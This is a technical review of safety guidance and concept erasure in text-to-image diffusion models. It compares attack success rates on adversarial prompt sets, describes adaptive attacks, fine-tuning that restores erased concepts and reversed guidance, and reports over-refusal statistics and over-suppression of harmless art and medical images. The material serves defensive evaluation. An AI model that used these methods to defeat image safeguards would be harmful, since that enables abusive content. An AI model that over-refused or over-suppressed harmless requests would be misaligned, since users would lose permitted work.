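According to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the mix of people a model draws can change with the guidance scale, so a fairness check at one scale may not hold at another. In most software, raising the scale also raises the weight of the negative prompt. A provider that lets users adjust the scale therefore needs to test several values.

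For art, the usual safety tests can count over-suppression as success. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) shows an automatic judge's response to a picture of a white statue of a nude woman. The judge labelled the picture a violation of the policy on nudity and gave it a safety score of 1. A method that dressed or removed the statue would have scored better. The hostile prompt sets also contain requests that many services would accept in some form. One prompt, used as an example in both *Decoupled Safety Control* and Choi and colleagues' paper, asks for an underwear advertisement. A good result would show someone in underwear, but an empty room would do just as well on attack success rate.

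No one seems to have measured the effect on medical images. The twenty-term list from safe latent diffusion includes "blood", "bodily fluids" and "suffering", so constant guidance with that list steers away from much of what a picture of an operation has to show.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it looks harmful. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of this for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. One prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the game Minecraft. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They tested systems released in 2023 and 2024 on a sample of 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful ones. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if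 the system refused it or drew something harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts on sexual topics refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |

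Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3's developer interface was safer than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either, so a safer system doesn't always refuse more harmless prompts. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful ones, which suggests that its filter reacts to the wrong features. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table shows, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to be refused.

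Cheng and colleagues left out guidance methods, on the grounds that these usually address only isolated problems. Their main measure wouldn't work for guidance, because guidance never produces a refusal. It returns a picture with something missing or changed, and the user may not know why, so over-suppression is harder to notice than a refusal. A developer can still run their prompts with and without guidance and check whether the guided picture shows what the prompt asked for.

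### A short test protocol

Li and colleagues test separately whether their Detect-and-Guide method removes unsafe content, whether it preserves related safe content, and whether ordinary prompts still work. The steps below cover the last two tests. A developer should run them with the same settings used for the safety tests.

1. Take at least 1,000 everyday captions and generate each image with and without guidance, using the same model, sampler, number of steps and random seeds. Record the share of images that change at all, the average LPIPS and the CLIP score against the caption.
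2. Generate a second unguided set with different seeds and compute its FID against the first. This shows how high the score gets by chance, and only the guided set's difference from it is informative.
3. Write about 200 prompts for legitimate subjects close to each unsafe concept. For nudity, these could include swimwear, classical sculpture, breastfeeding and anatomical drawings. For violence, they could include surgery, first-aid training and war photography. Have people check whether each picture still shows the subject. With 200 images, a result of 90% is accurate to about four percentage points either way.
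4. For prompts such as "a doctor" or "people at a beach", generate 100 images each and compare the mix of gender, age and skin tone with and without guidance. Use the same images to check whether variety has fallen.
5. Show people pairs of images in random order, without telling them which is guided, and report wins, losses and ties separately.
6. Repeat all of this after any change to the word list, the guidance scale, the sampler or the model.

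## Testing against prompts written to get past the guidance

Tests on harmless images measure the side effects of guidance. To measure how much it protects, researchers run it on prompts written to defeat safeguards. Most papers use the same four public sets of prompts optimised to draw out content that a safeguard is supposed to block: Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk (or UnlearnDiff) and MMA-Diffusion.

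### Why a fixed correction can fail

A constant weight limits how hard the guidance can push back. Suppose the concept text moves the noise prediction one unit toward nudity, measured from the empty prompt's prediction, and the user's prompt moves it $r$ units in the same direction. With an ordinary negative prompt, the total push toward nudity is

$$s\,r - (s-1)$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, a mildly suggestive prompt with $r = 0.5$ gives 3.75 − 6.5 = −2.75, so the image moves away from nudity. A prompt with $r = 3$ gives 22.5 − 6.5 = +16, so the image moves toward nudity and the negative prompt has little effect. The prompt outweighs the negative prompt whenever $r$ is above 0.87. Safe latent diffusion also caps its correction, and the prompt outweighs that correction once $r$ exceeds 2, even with the momentum of the method's strongest settings.

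In CRG, by contrast, the weight grows with the prompt's pull. Apart from a threshold and a history term, the weight is $r - \tfrac12$, so the correction keeps growing with $r$, however large $r$ is.

However, all these methods measure the pull along the direction of a concept given in words. If a prompt leads to nudity without resembling the listed words, $r$ may be small and CRG may do nothing. SAFREE has a similar weakness because it also depends on a list of unsafe phrases. Even prompts people can't read end up in the same space of text vectors, where Yoon and colleagues argue a filter can find them, but a prompt can be in that space without being close to any phrase on the list.

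*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes another weakness in ordinary guidance, which amplifies the difference between the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt. An adversarial prompt can influence the image through that difference. The paper's method, TraSCE, anchors the guidance to the empty prompt's prediction and adds a step that shrinks the difference.

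Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that adding negative prompts to a weight-edited model often improves its defence only marginally, and sometimes weakens it. A likely reason is that the edited model can still produce nude images but no longer connects them with the word "nudity", which makes the word less useful in a negative prompt. Replacing the written negative prompts with learned vectors consistently improved the defence against nudity and violence.

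### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Choi and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using 50 denoising steps and NudeNet as the detector. The table shows attack success rates for nudity. The last five rows cover weight-editing methods.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, first set | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| Safe latent diffusion, Medium | 95.6% | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
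| Safe latent diffusion, Strong | 92.6% | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% |
| Safe latent diffusion, Max | 78.9% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| SAFREE | 50.5% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% |
| Na and colleagues' method | 32.6% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% |
| Negative prompt | 21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% |
| TraSCE | 16.8% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 49.0% |
| DNG | 22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| CRG | 1.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% |
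| ESD | 2.1% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CA | 60.0% | 63.6% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| MACE | 13.7% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| UCE | 15.8% | 29.8% | 12.0% | 36.4% |
| RECE | 8.4% | 37.7% | 15.5% | 69.5% |

Safe latent diffusion gives little protection against these prompts. The Medium setting makes practically no difference, and Max still lets through most of the prompts in every set except UnlearnDiffAtk, where it lets through half. A plain negative prompt does far better. TraSCE is only slightly better than the negative prompt on three of the sets and worse on MMA-Diffusion, and it takes 3.6 times as long to generate an image.

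CRG has the lowest rate on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where DNG and MACE do slightly better. The first Ring-A-Bell set appears to contain 95 prompts, so CRG's 1.1% is a single image, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. On two other Ring-A-Bell sets, CRG let through 2.1% of the prompts. MMA-Diffusion gives a more precise figure because it has 1,000 prompts, and about one in six of them still succeeds against CRG.

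The comparison also favours CRG somewhat, because Choi and colleagues selected its seven sexual terms using images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, two of the sets in the table. To test how much the wording mattered, they replaced these with eight terms from the chatbot Grok. CRG's rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion. It still had the lowest rate on P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, but DNG had the lowest on MMA-Diffusion, at 22.9%. The negative prompt did slightly better with Grok's terms than with the selected ones.

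*Decoupled Safety Control* avoids this problem by choosing its settings on prompts that aren't in the tests. Adding its controller (DSC) to safe latent diffusion lowered the attack success rate from 48.1% to 8.9% on Ring-A-Bell, from 62.9% to 6.0% on UnlearnDiff and from 88.1% to 16.9% on MMA-Diffusion. Adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 2.5%. DSC and CRG have almost the same attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion, although the figures come from different papers.

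### Violence and newer models

Violence is harder to suppress than nudity. Choi and colleagues tested three Ring-A-Bell sets for violence on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a short list of terms such as "blood" and "weapon" and Q16 as the detector. Without guidance, 96% to 99% of the prompts succeeded. The success rate was 63% to 76% with a negative prompt, 61% to 74% with SAFREE, 54% to 68% with TraSCE, 35% to 40% with DNG and 25% to 30% with CRG.

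Protection against one harm hardly carries over to another. When CRG had only its nudity terms, 87% to 91% of the violent prompts succeeded. With separate corrections for both harms, 22% to 26% succeeded, slightly fewer than with the violence correction alone.

The improvement from DSC was also smaller on a broader set of 10,000 prompts covering seven kinds of harm. DSC lowered the average estimated probability of an inappropriate image from 0.170 to 0.131 with safe latent diffusion and from 0.153 to 0.088 with SAFREE.

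Choi and colleagues repeated the nudity tests on two newer models:

| Method | SDXL: P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | SD 3: P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% |
| SAFREE | 43.7% | 23.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| DNG | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% |
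| CRG | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% |

The ranking stays much the same, and the negative prompt again beats SAFREE everywhere. But the low rates don't show that guidance is stronger on these models. The prompt sets are older than Stable Diffusion 3, and even without guidance, MMA-Diffusion succeeds only about half as often on either model as on version 1.4. Prompts optimised for the newer models might succeed considerably more often.

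DSC also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Added to SAFREE, it lowered the rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

### Why a plain negative prompt beats safe latent diffusion here

On I2P, safe latent diffusion at its two strongest settings did better than a negative prompt. The result reversed on the first Ring-A-Bell set, where the negative prompt let through 21% of the prompts and safe latent diffusion at Max, its strongest setting, let through 79%.

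The formulas don't explain this reversal, because with the same words Max should push at least as hard as a negative prompt.

In the I2P comparison, negative prompting and safe latent diffusion used the same twenty terms. In the newer test, the negative prompt had seven sexual terms, while safe latent diffusion probably kept its broad default list.

Results from other papers support this explanation. When Na and colleagues gave safe latent diffusion a list of seventeen sexual terms, only 24% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded, though they don't report the strength setting they used. Xiang and colleagues also found an advantage for lists specific to one harm.

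The weakness also appears with prompts that aren't hostile. When Yoon and colleagues tested nudity on I2P, safe latent diffusion's Max setting lowered the nudity rate only from 17.8% to 11.5%, while SAFREE, with its sexual terms, lowered it to 3.4%. Safe latent diffusion's poor results are therefore probably due more to its default word list than to its method. A provider that already uses the method should try a specific list before replacing it.

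### Why the same method scores differently in different papers

The next table compares published attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The safe latent diffusion figures from Yoon and colleagues and from Choi and colleagues are for the Max setting.

| Source | Ring-A-Bell: no guidance | Safe latent diffusion | SAFREE | MMA-Diffusion: no guidance | Safe latent diffusion | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
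| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7% | 48.1% | 27.8% | 96.2% | 88.1% | 60.1% |
| Choi and colleagues, first set | 92.6% | 78.9% | 50.5% | 94.9% | 88.5% | 61.1% |
| Na and colleagues | 92% | 24% | 64% | not tested | | |

The three papers' results on MMA-Diffusion differ by no more than five percentage points. On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE's reported rate ranges from 11% to 64%, and the results conflict on whether SAFREE is better than safe latent diffusion.

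Different prompts explain part of this. Na and colleagues attribute SAFREE's poor result to their use of the 95 prompts released with Ring-A-Bell, which are harder than the version in SAFREE's own paper. *Decoupled Safety Control* uses a selection of 79 prompts. The rates from Yoon and colleagues are also consistent with a set of 79, apparently the same selection. But SAFREE let through 9 of them in one paper and 22 in the other, so something besides the prompts must differ.

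One possible cause is the sampler. When Choi and colleagues switched to a sampler that adds no fresh noise, SAFREE's rate on P4D fell from 52.9% to 37.7%, close to the 38.4% in SAFREE's own paper. On MMA-Diffusion, the same switch raised the negative prompt's rate from 45.3% to 59.8% but lowered CRG's from 16.4% to 9.9%. Changing the sampler can therefore make one method look better and another worse.

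Differences between implementations may matter even more. The weight-editing method ESD let through 87.3% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in one paper, 62.8% in another and 24.2% in a third. With about 1,000 prompts, those gaps are too large to be due to chance. The researchers may have used different versions of the edited model.

Papers also differ in how they count unsafe images. Choi and colleagues count an image as unsafe if NudeNet's score is above 0.6, while Na and colleagues count any image in which NudeNet finds one of four kinds of exposed body part.

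*Decoupled Safety Control* scores the same MMA-Diffusion images in five ways, which shows how much the choice of judge matters. ShieldGemma2 and Llama Guard 4 are models built to recognise unsafe content. Both methods in this table run on top of safe latent diffusion.

| Judge | With Safety-Guided Flow | With DSC |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| ShieldGemma2 | 43.1% | 12.8% |
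| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% |

DSC scores better with every judge, but NudeNet clearly underestimates how many of Safety-Guided Flow's images people consider unsafe. Automatic judges can also exaggerate a gain. On the broader set of seven harms, adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the original classifier's average by 42% but the average from human ratings by only 18%. The judges may agree more closely on violence, for which Na and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between the scores from GPT-4o and Q16 across models and settings.

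A developer choosing between methods should therefore compare results within one paper or, preferably, run all the methods with the same prompts, word list, sampler and detector. Small differences on the small prompt sets mean little. For example, on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, SAFREE let through two images (2.5%) with DSC added and four (5.1%) with Safety-Guided Flow added.

### Attacks designed against a particular defence

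A fixed set of prompts tests a new defence only against existing attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the prompt until it gets past the defence. Choi and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* all use existing prompt sets, so their low rates are lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further. A prompt with a 2% chance of success per image has an 18% chance over ten independent attempts.

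Two related defences did face attacks designed against them, though neither works by subtracting a negative prompt. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a safeguard that recognises unsafe requests from the prompt's text vectors. The paper tests it with attacks adapted to it, assuming the attacker knows both the generator and the defence. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, at most 1.84% of prompts both got past the safeguard and produced harmful images. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the attacker's goals, since the text vectors must contain unsafe meaning to produce an unsafe image, and the safeguard detects that meaning.

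This is much better evidence than a test on old prompts. However, the people who created the defence also designed the attacks, and someone else might find a stronger attack. The argument also depends on the safeguard recognising every kind of text vector that can lead the generator to produce unsafe content.

*PromptSafe* (2025) combines learned defensive vectors with a gate that estimates how harmful a prompt is, and it reports attacks on both parts. Interfering with the training of the vectors clearly weakened the defense. An ordinary user can't do this, but someone with access to the training process might. The paper also reports strong robustness in a separate test with 200 harmful prompts from two existing attack techniques.

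Na and colleagues ran a partly adaptive test. They added several safeguards to DUO, a weight-editing method, and ran an attack that uses access to the model's weights. Their own method gave the most additional protection against violence. But the attack seems to have targeted the edited model, so the test doesn't measure how well the added safeguards withstand an attacker who knows about them.

Choi and colleagues write that CRG may remain vulnerable to subtle or adaptive prompts and that its presence score reflects only the concept the developer named. They describe CRG as one layer of defence among several. *Decoupled Safety Control* acknowledges that public prompt sets don't cover every real use and that people may still get around its safeguards. Na and colleagues warn that attackers could target the external detectors their method relies on.

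*DiSCO* (2026) starts from the failures that remain after other defences are applied. It uses a few of a system's own safe and unsafe images, labelled by people, to search for words that make the result safer when added to a prompt. Developers can also use such failures for testing by collecting prompts that got past their own system, keeping some of them out of any tuning, and generating several images from each after every change. A service that expects determined attackers also needs testers who know how the defence works and have permission to try to defeat it.

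## What remains when others control the software or the weights

Negative guidance is part of the sampling program, which does the subtraction after the network makes its predictions. The model weights contain no negative prompt or list of unsafe terms, so the provider can enforce the guidance only where its own program does the sampling.

Users of a hosted service can try hostile prompts, but they can't change the guidance formula unless the provider exposes a setting such as the guidance scale. Someone who downloads a model chooses the software that runs it, so they can keep or drop the default guidance. If someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new images) or edited it to remove a concept, the software may still apply the guidance, but the network's predictions have changed, so the same guidance text may no longer have the same effect.

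Hosting an image generator helps suppress unsafe content only if the host uses the safeguards. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues tried the generator on Lexica, the site that supplied the I2P prompts, with examples whose images Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker would have withheld. The site generated the images, apparently without restriction.

### Reversed guidance and hidden censorship

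Schramowski and colleagues warned that someone could reverse the direction of their guidance to build a model that generates mainly inappropriate content. They also feared hidden censorship, so they called for every model using the method to disclose what it suppresses.

Reversal is mostly a risk with downloaded models, where the user controls the sampler. Censorship is a greater worry on hosted services, because users can't inspect the program. Disclosure also has a practical benefit, since a user who knows the service suppresses "blood" will understand why a surgical scene looks wrong.

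### Training the subtraction into the weights

If the weights are going to be public, a developer can try to move the effect of the guidance into them. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method for this called erased stable diffusion (ESD). It needs only the name of the concept and no images. A frozen copy of the original model makes two noise predictions, one for the concept $n$ and one for the empty prompt. The method combines them by the rule for negative guidance and trains a second copy to give the result whenever the prompt is $n$:

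$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(n) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{old}}(n) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that for one latent element the old model predicts 0.10 for the empty prompt and 0.15 for "nudity". At $\eta = 1$ the new model learns to predict 0.05 for "nudity". Classifier-free guidance at a scale of 7.5 then amplifies the difference from the empty prompt, giving 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.275, where the original model would have given 0.475. Typing "nudity" now pushes the image away from the concept, whatever software runs the model.

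The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and suits removing an artist's style only when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for removing nudity. With one image per I2P prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, and ESD-u at $\eta = 1$ produced 134.

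A stronger edit does more damage to unrelated content. Raising the edit strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

Gandikota and colleagues argued that users can easily circumvent guidance during sampling but can't circumvent an edit to the weights, even with access to them. The second claim would make the edited weights safe to distribute, but later studies contradict it. The first claim still holds.

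### How long an edit lasts

Adversarial prompts still get ESD models to produce nudity, at rates that vary widely between papers. More fundamentally, further training can undo the ESD edit, even by accident.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then fine-tuned it on images that they had not chosen to restore the erased concepts. For the celebrity test, for example, they erased 100 celebrities and trained on pictures of others. The unsafe-content test used I2P prompts with at least a 70% chance of an inappropriate image. These are the results for four of the methods:

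| Method | Erased celebrities recognised, before | After | Unsafe images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning barely weakened UCE's suppression, but that suppression was already weak on unsafe content, since about two thirds of UCE's images were unsafe before fine-tuning. MACE appears to work best on unsafe content. Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove, in a simplified linear model, that some of the concept must return whenever the fine-tuning updates overlap at all with what the edit removed.

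In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on pictures of Pokémon, which contain nothing unsafe. They compared ordinary training with LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When both the ESD edit and the later fine-tuning used LoRA, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both changed the full model, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When the edit changed the full model and the fine-tuning used LoRA, it hardly changed (9.2% to 8.9%). The unsafe content returned early in training, before the model had learned the cartoon style, so keeping the training short does not prevent it.

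*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) scored eleven weight-editing methods on how well they survive harmless fine-tuning, with higher scores for more durable methods. ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.95 after LoRA training on everyday photographs and 0.68 after full training on them. LoRA training therefore seems to do little damage to an edit made to the full model, and to be harmful mainly when the edit is itself a LoRA, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the result above.

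The language of the captions mattered more. ESD averaged 0.29 after full training with Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi captions, and its average was about as low on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. RECE was the most durable method overall, scoring 0.98 on everyday photographs and averaging 0.74 across the four languages.

These scores are only good for ranking the methods, because at least one of them doesn't fit the formula printed in the paper. That formula gives 0.5 when fine-tuning changes nothing. The SalUn method started with only 0.2% harmful images, so it couldn't score above 0.55, yet one of its reported scores is 1.0. The more useful finding for a provider is that image quality and prompt-following mostly improved during fine-tuning, so a provider running the usual checks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

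Two shorter experiments also found that fine-tuning can undo edits to a model. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that 12 of 43 images from an edited FLUX model lost their "safe" label after fine-tuning, although others gained it, for a net loss of only three. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model edited with ESD-u to remove golf balls generated them again after training on just 50 images, and that ESD-x was about four times as robust. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changes. If the difference in robustness also holds for nudity, ESD-u, the version recommended for removing nudity, is easier to undo than ESD-x.

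Deliberate retraining can restore an erased concept even faster. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a test that retrained edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps, at most 18.5% of the images from ESD, UCE and two other methods were still free of the style, compared with 72.5% for AdvUnlearn, which trains against attacks. UCE's good record with unrelated images therefore doesn't hold when someone retrains the model to recover the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) concludes from similar tests of ESD and UCE that such edits often change only surface behaviour and leave the model able to draw the concept.

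### Negative prompts on an edited model

A provider that runs the sampler could combine a weight edit with guidance, so that each might catch what the other misses. Shin and colleagues tested this on four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with DUO, a method that uses pairs of unsafe and safe images. The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the edited model keeps to the original, so a lower $\beta$ means a stronger edit.

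They then added either safe latent diffusion at its Medium setting or SAFREE, with a written list of 17 sexual terms or four terms for violence. The nudity test used the 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the violence test used 150 of the worst I2P prompts. The table shows the share of images that the detector classified as safe. The "vector" columns show results for the remedy described below.

| Harm and $\beta$ | DUO alone | Safe latent diffusion, words | Safe latent diffusion, vector | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, vector |
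|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Nudity, 1000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| Nudity, 2000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Violence, 1000 | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 79.3% | 94.7% |
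| Violence, 2000 | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 83.3% |

For nudity, safe latent diffusion with written terms improved safety by at most five percentage points. SAFREE made two of the four models less safe, and the worse of the two lost about eight safe images out of 95. For violence, both methods made the most strongly edited model less safe but the two most lightly edited models much safer. Shin and colleagues call the gains for violence marginal because they compare methods at equal similarity to the original model's images. The safety figures alone do not support calling the methods "ineffective" against violence in lightly edited models.

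The lightest edit may even have weakened protection against nudity. Na and colleagues blocked 76% of Ring-A-Bell prompts on the unedited model, using safe latent diffusion with seventeen sexual terms. The same method blocked 48.4% on the lightly edited model. Na and colleagues may have used a stronger setting, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### Why the words stop working

An edited model has learned not to respond to words like "Sexual Acts". The direction these words produce no longer points toward nudity, so subtracting it does little to prevent nude images. Adversarial prompts still make the same model generate nude images, so other text vectors must still represent nudity.

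The formula for ESD suggests that using the erased word as a negative prompt could even push the image toward the erased concept, though Shin and colleagues tested only DUO. In the example above, the edited model predicts 0.05 for "nudity" and 0.10 for the empty prompt. The difference is −0.05, so subtracting it adds 0.05 in the direction of nudity. The effect may differ in practice because a real network won't match its training target exactly, and ESD-u also changes the empty-prompt prediction. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that using the same word in both the edit and the negative prompt gives extra protection.

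### Recovering the concept from images

The remedy is to find a text vector that still means nudity to the edited model. Shin and colleagues take unsafe images, add noise to them, and adjust a single vector $c$ until the edited model predicts that noise as well as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged:

$$c_* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c)\rVert^2$$

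The vector then replaces the written terms in safe latent diffusion or SAFREE. For nudity, the search used 77 images generated by the original model and took about 15 minutes per edited model.

The vector beat the written terms in all 16 comparisons, most clearly on lightly edited models. With safe latent diffusion at $\beta = 2000$, the share of safe images rose from 48.4% to 93.7% for nudity and from 58.0% to 76.0% for violence.

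It also changed the images more, lowering similarity to the original model's output (one minus LPIPS) from 0.78 to 0.71 in that nudity test and from 0.83 to 0.79 in the violence test. For nudity, a stronger edit without guidance does almost as well, since DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ gives 92.6% safe images at a similarity of 0.70. For violence, the remedy keeps images closer to the original output than DUO alone at $\beta = 500$, which reaches about the same safety, 75.3%, but a similarity of only 0.63.

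A vector found on one edited version also worked on the other three, blocking at least 90% of the nudity prompts. A provider that updates its edit may therefore not need a new search each time. But the first search requires a set of harmful images, and legal limits apply to any such collection. The vector also needs protection, because the unedited model draws harmful images when given the vector as a prompt.

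### What ordinary fine-tuning does to guidance

No published study seems to have measured negative guidance on the same model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The main results in *SPQR* and *Unstable Unlearning* cover only weight edits. The closest evidence comes from the comparison of eleven models by Brack and colleagues, which included three popular versions of Stable Diffusion that other people had tuned for particular uses. These are the shares of inappropriate images on the sexual prompts in I2P:

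| Model | Unguided | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29% | 8% | 5% |
| Epic Diffusion | 28% | 7% | 4% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 26% | 10% | 8% |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 44% | 22% | 17% |

Guidance still works on all three tuned models, but not equally well. The negative prompt cuts inappropriate images by about three quarters in Epic Diffusion but only by half in Cutesexyrobutts, which its makers tuned for sexualised pictures. Dreamlike Photoreal is slightly safer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 without guidance but slightly less safe with it.

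Guidance may well survive fine-tuning better than a weight edit. Later training can reverse an edit, but guidance depends on the model still associating the word "nudity" with nudity, which training on unrelated pictures is unlikely to change. If fine-tuning makes nudity more common without changing that association, the same negative prompt will have to counteract a stronger tendency to generate it. A provider that fine-tunes models for customers should rerun its safety tests with guidance switched on after every training run.

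### Layers that combine well

Guidance is easiest to justify combining with an output classifier, because the classifier checks the finished picture and doesn't depend on the words in the negative prompt. If a detector also steers the sampling, the provider should use a different one to check the output, or both layers may miss the same images.

Guidance methods that rely on different signals can also work together. Adding reference images to SAFREE's text filter made it harder to attack in the earlier tests. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses SAFREE combined with Safety-Guided Flow as a baseline.

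Weight edits need more care. They combine reliably with negative guidance only if the edited model still represents the concept that the negative signal describes. When the model is also fine-tuned, the order of the steps matters. Kim, Choi and colleagues make the safety edit as a separate LoRA, remove it while the model learns new material, and put it back for image generation. This kept the edit effective without reducing performance on the new task. But the method suits providers that run the model themselves, because users of a public release can leave out the LoRA, just as they can turn off guidance.

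Filtering the training data was the first measure to be combined with guidance. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that the two together work better than either alone, but their figures only partly support this. Under the Max setting, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced a slightly smaller share of inappropriate images than version 1.4 on sexual prompts (5% versus 6%), which the filter had targeted, and on self-harm prompts (6% versus 7%). The combination also did better on the "[country] body" prompts. However, the share was higher with filtering for hate (15% versus 9%) and harassment (14% versus 9%). Across all categories, the combination had no advantage over guidance alone.

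The filter may not be the cause, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Brack and colleagues found the same small benefit on sexual prompts. With a negative prompt, 9% of images were inappropriate in version 1.4, 6% in version 2.0 and 5% in version 2.1. For someone releasing weights, filtering has one advantage over guidance, which is that it still applies when other people run the model. But version 2.0 still produced about half as many nude images as version 1.4, and a user can fine-tune it on whatever the filter removed.
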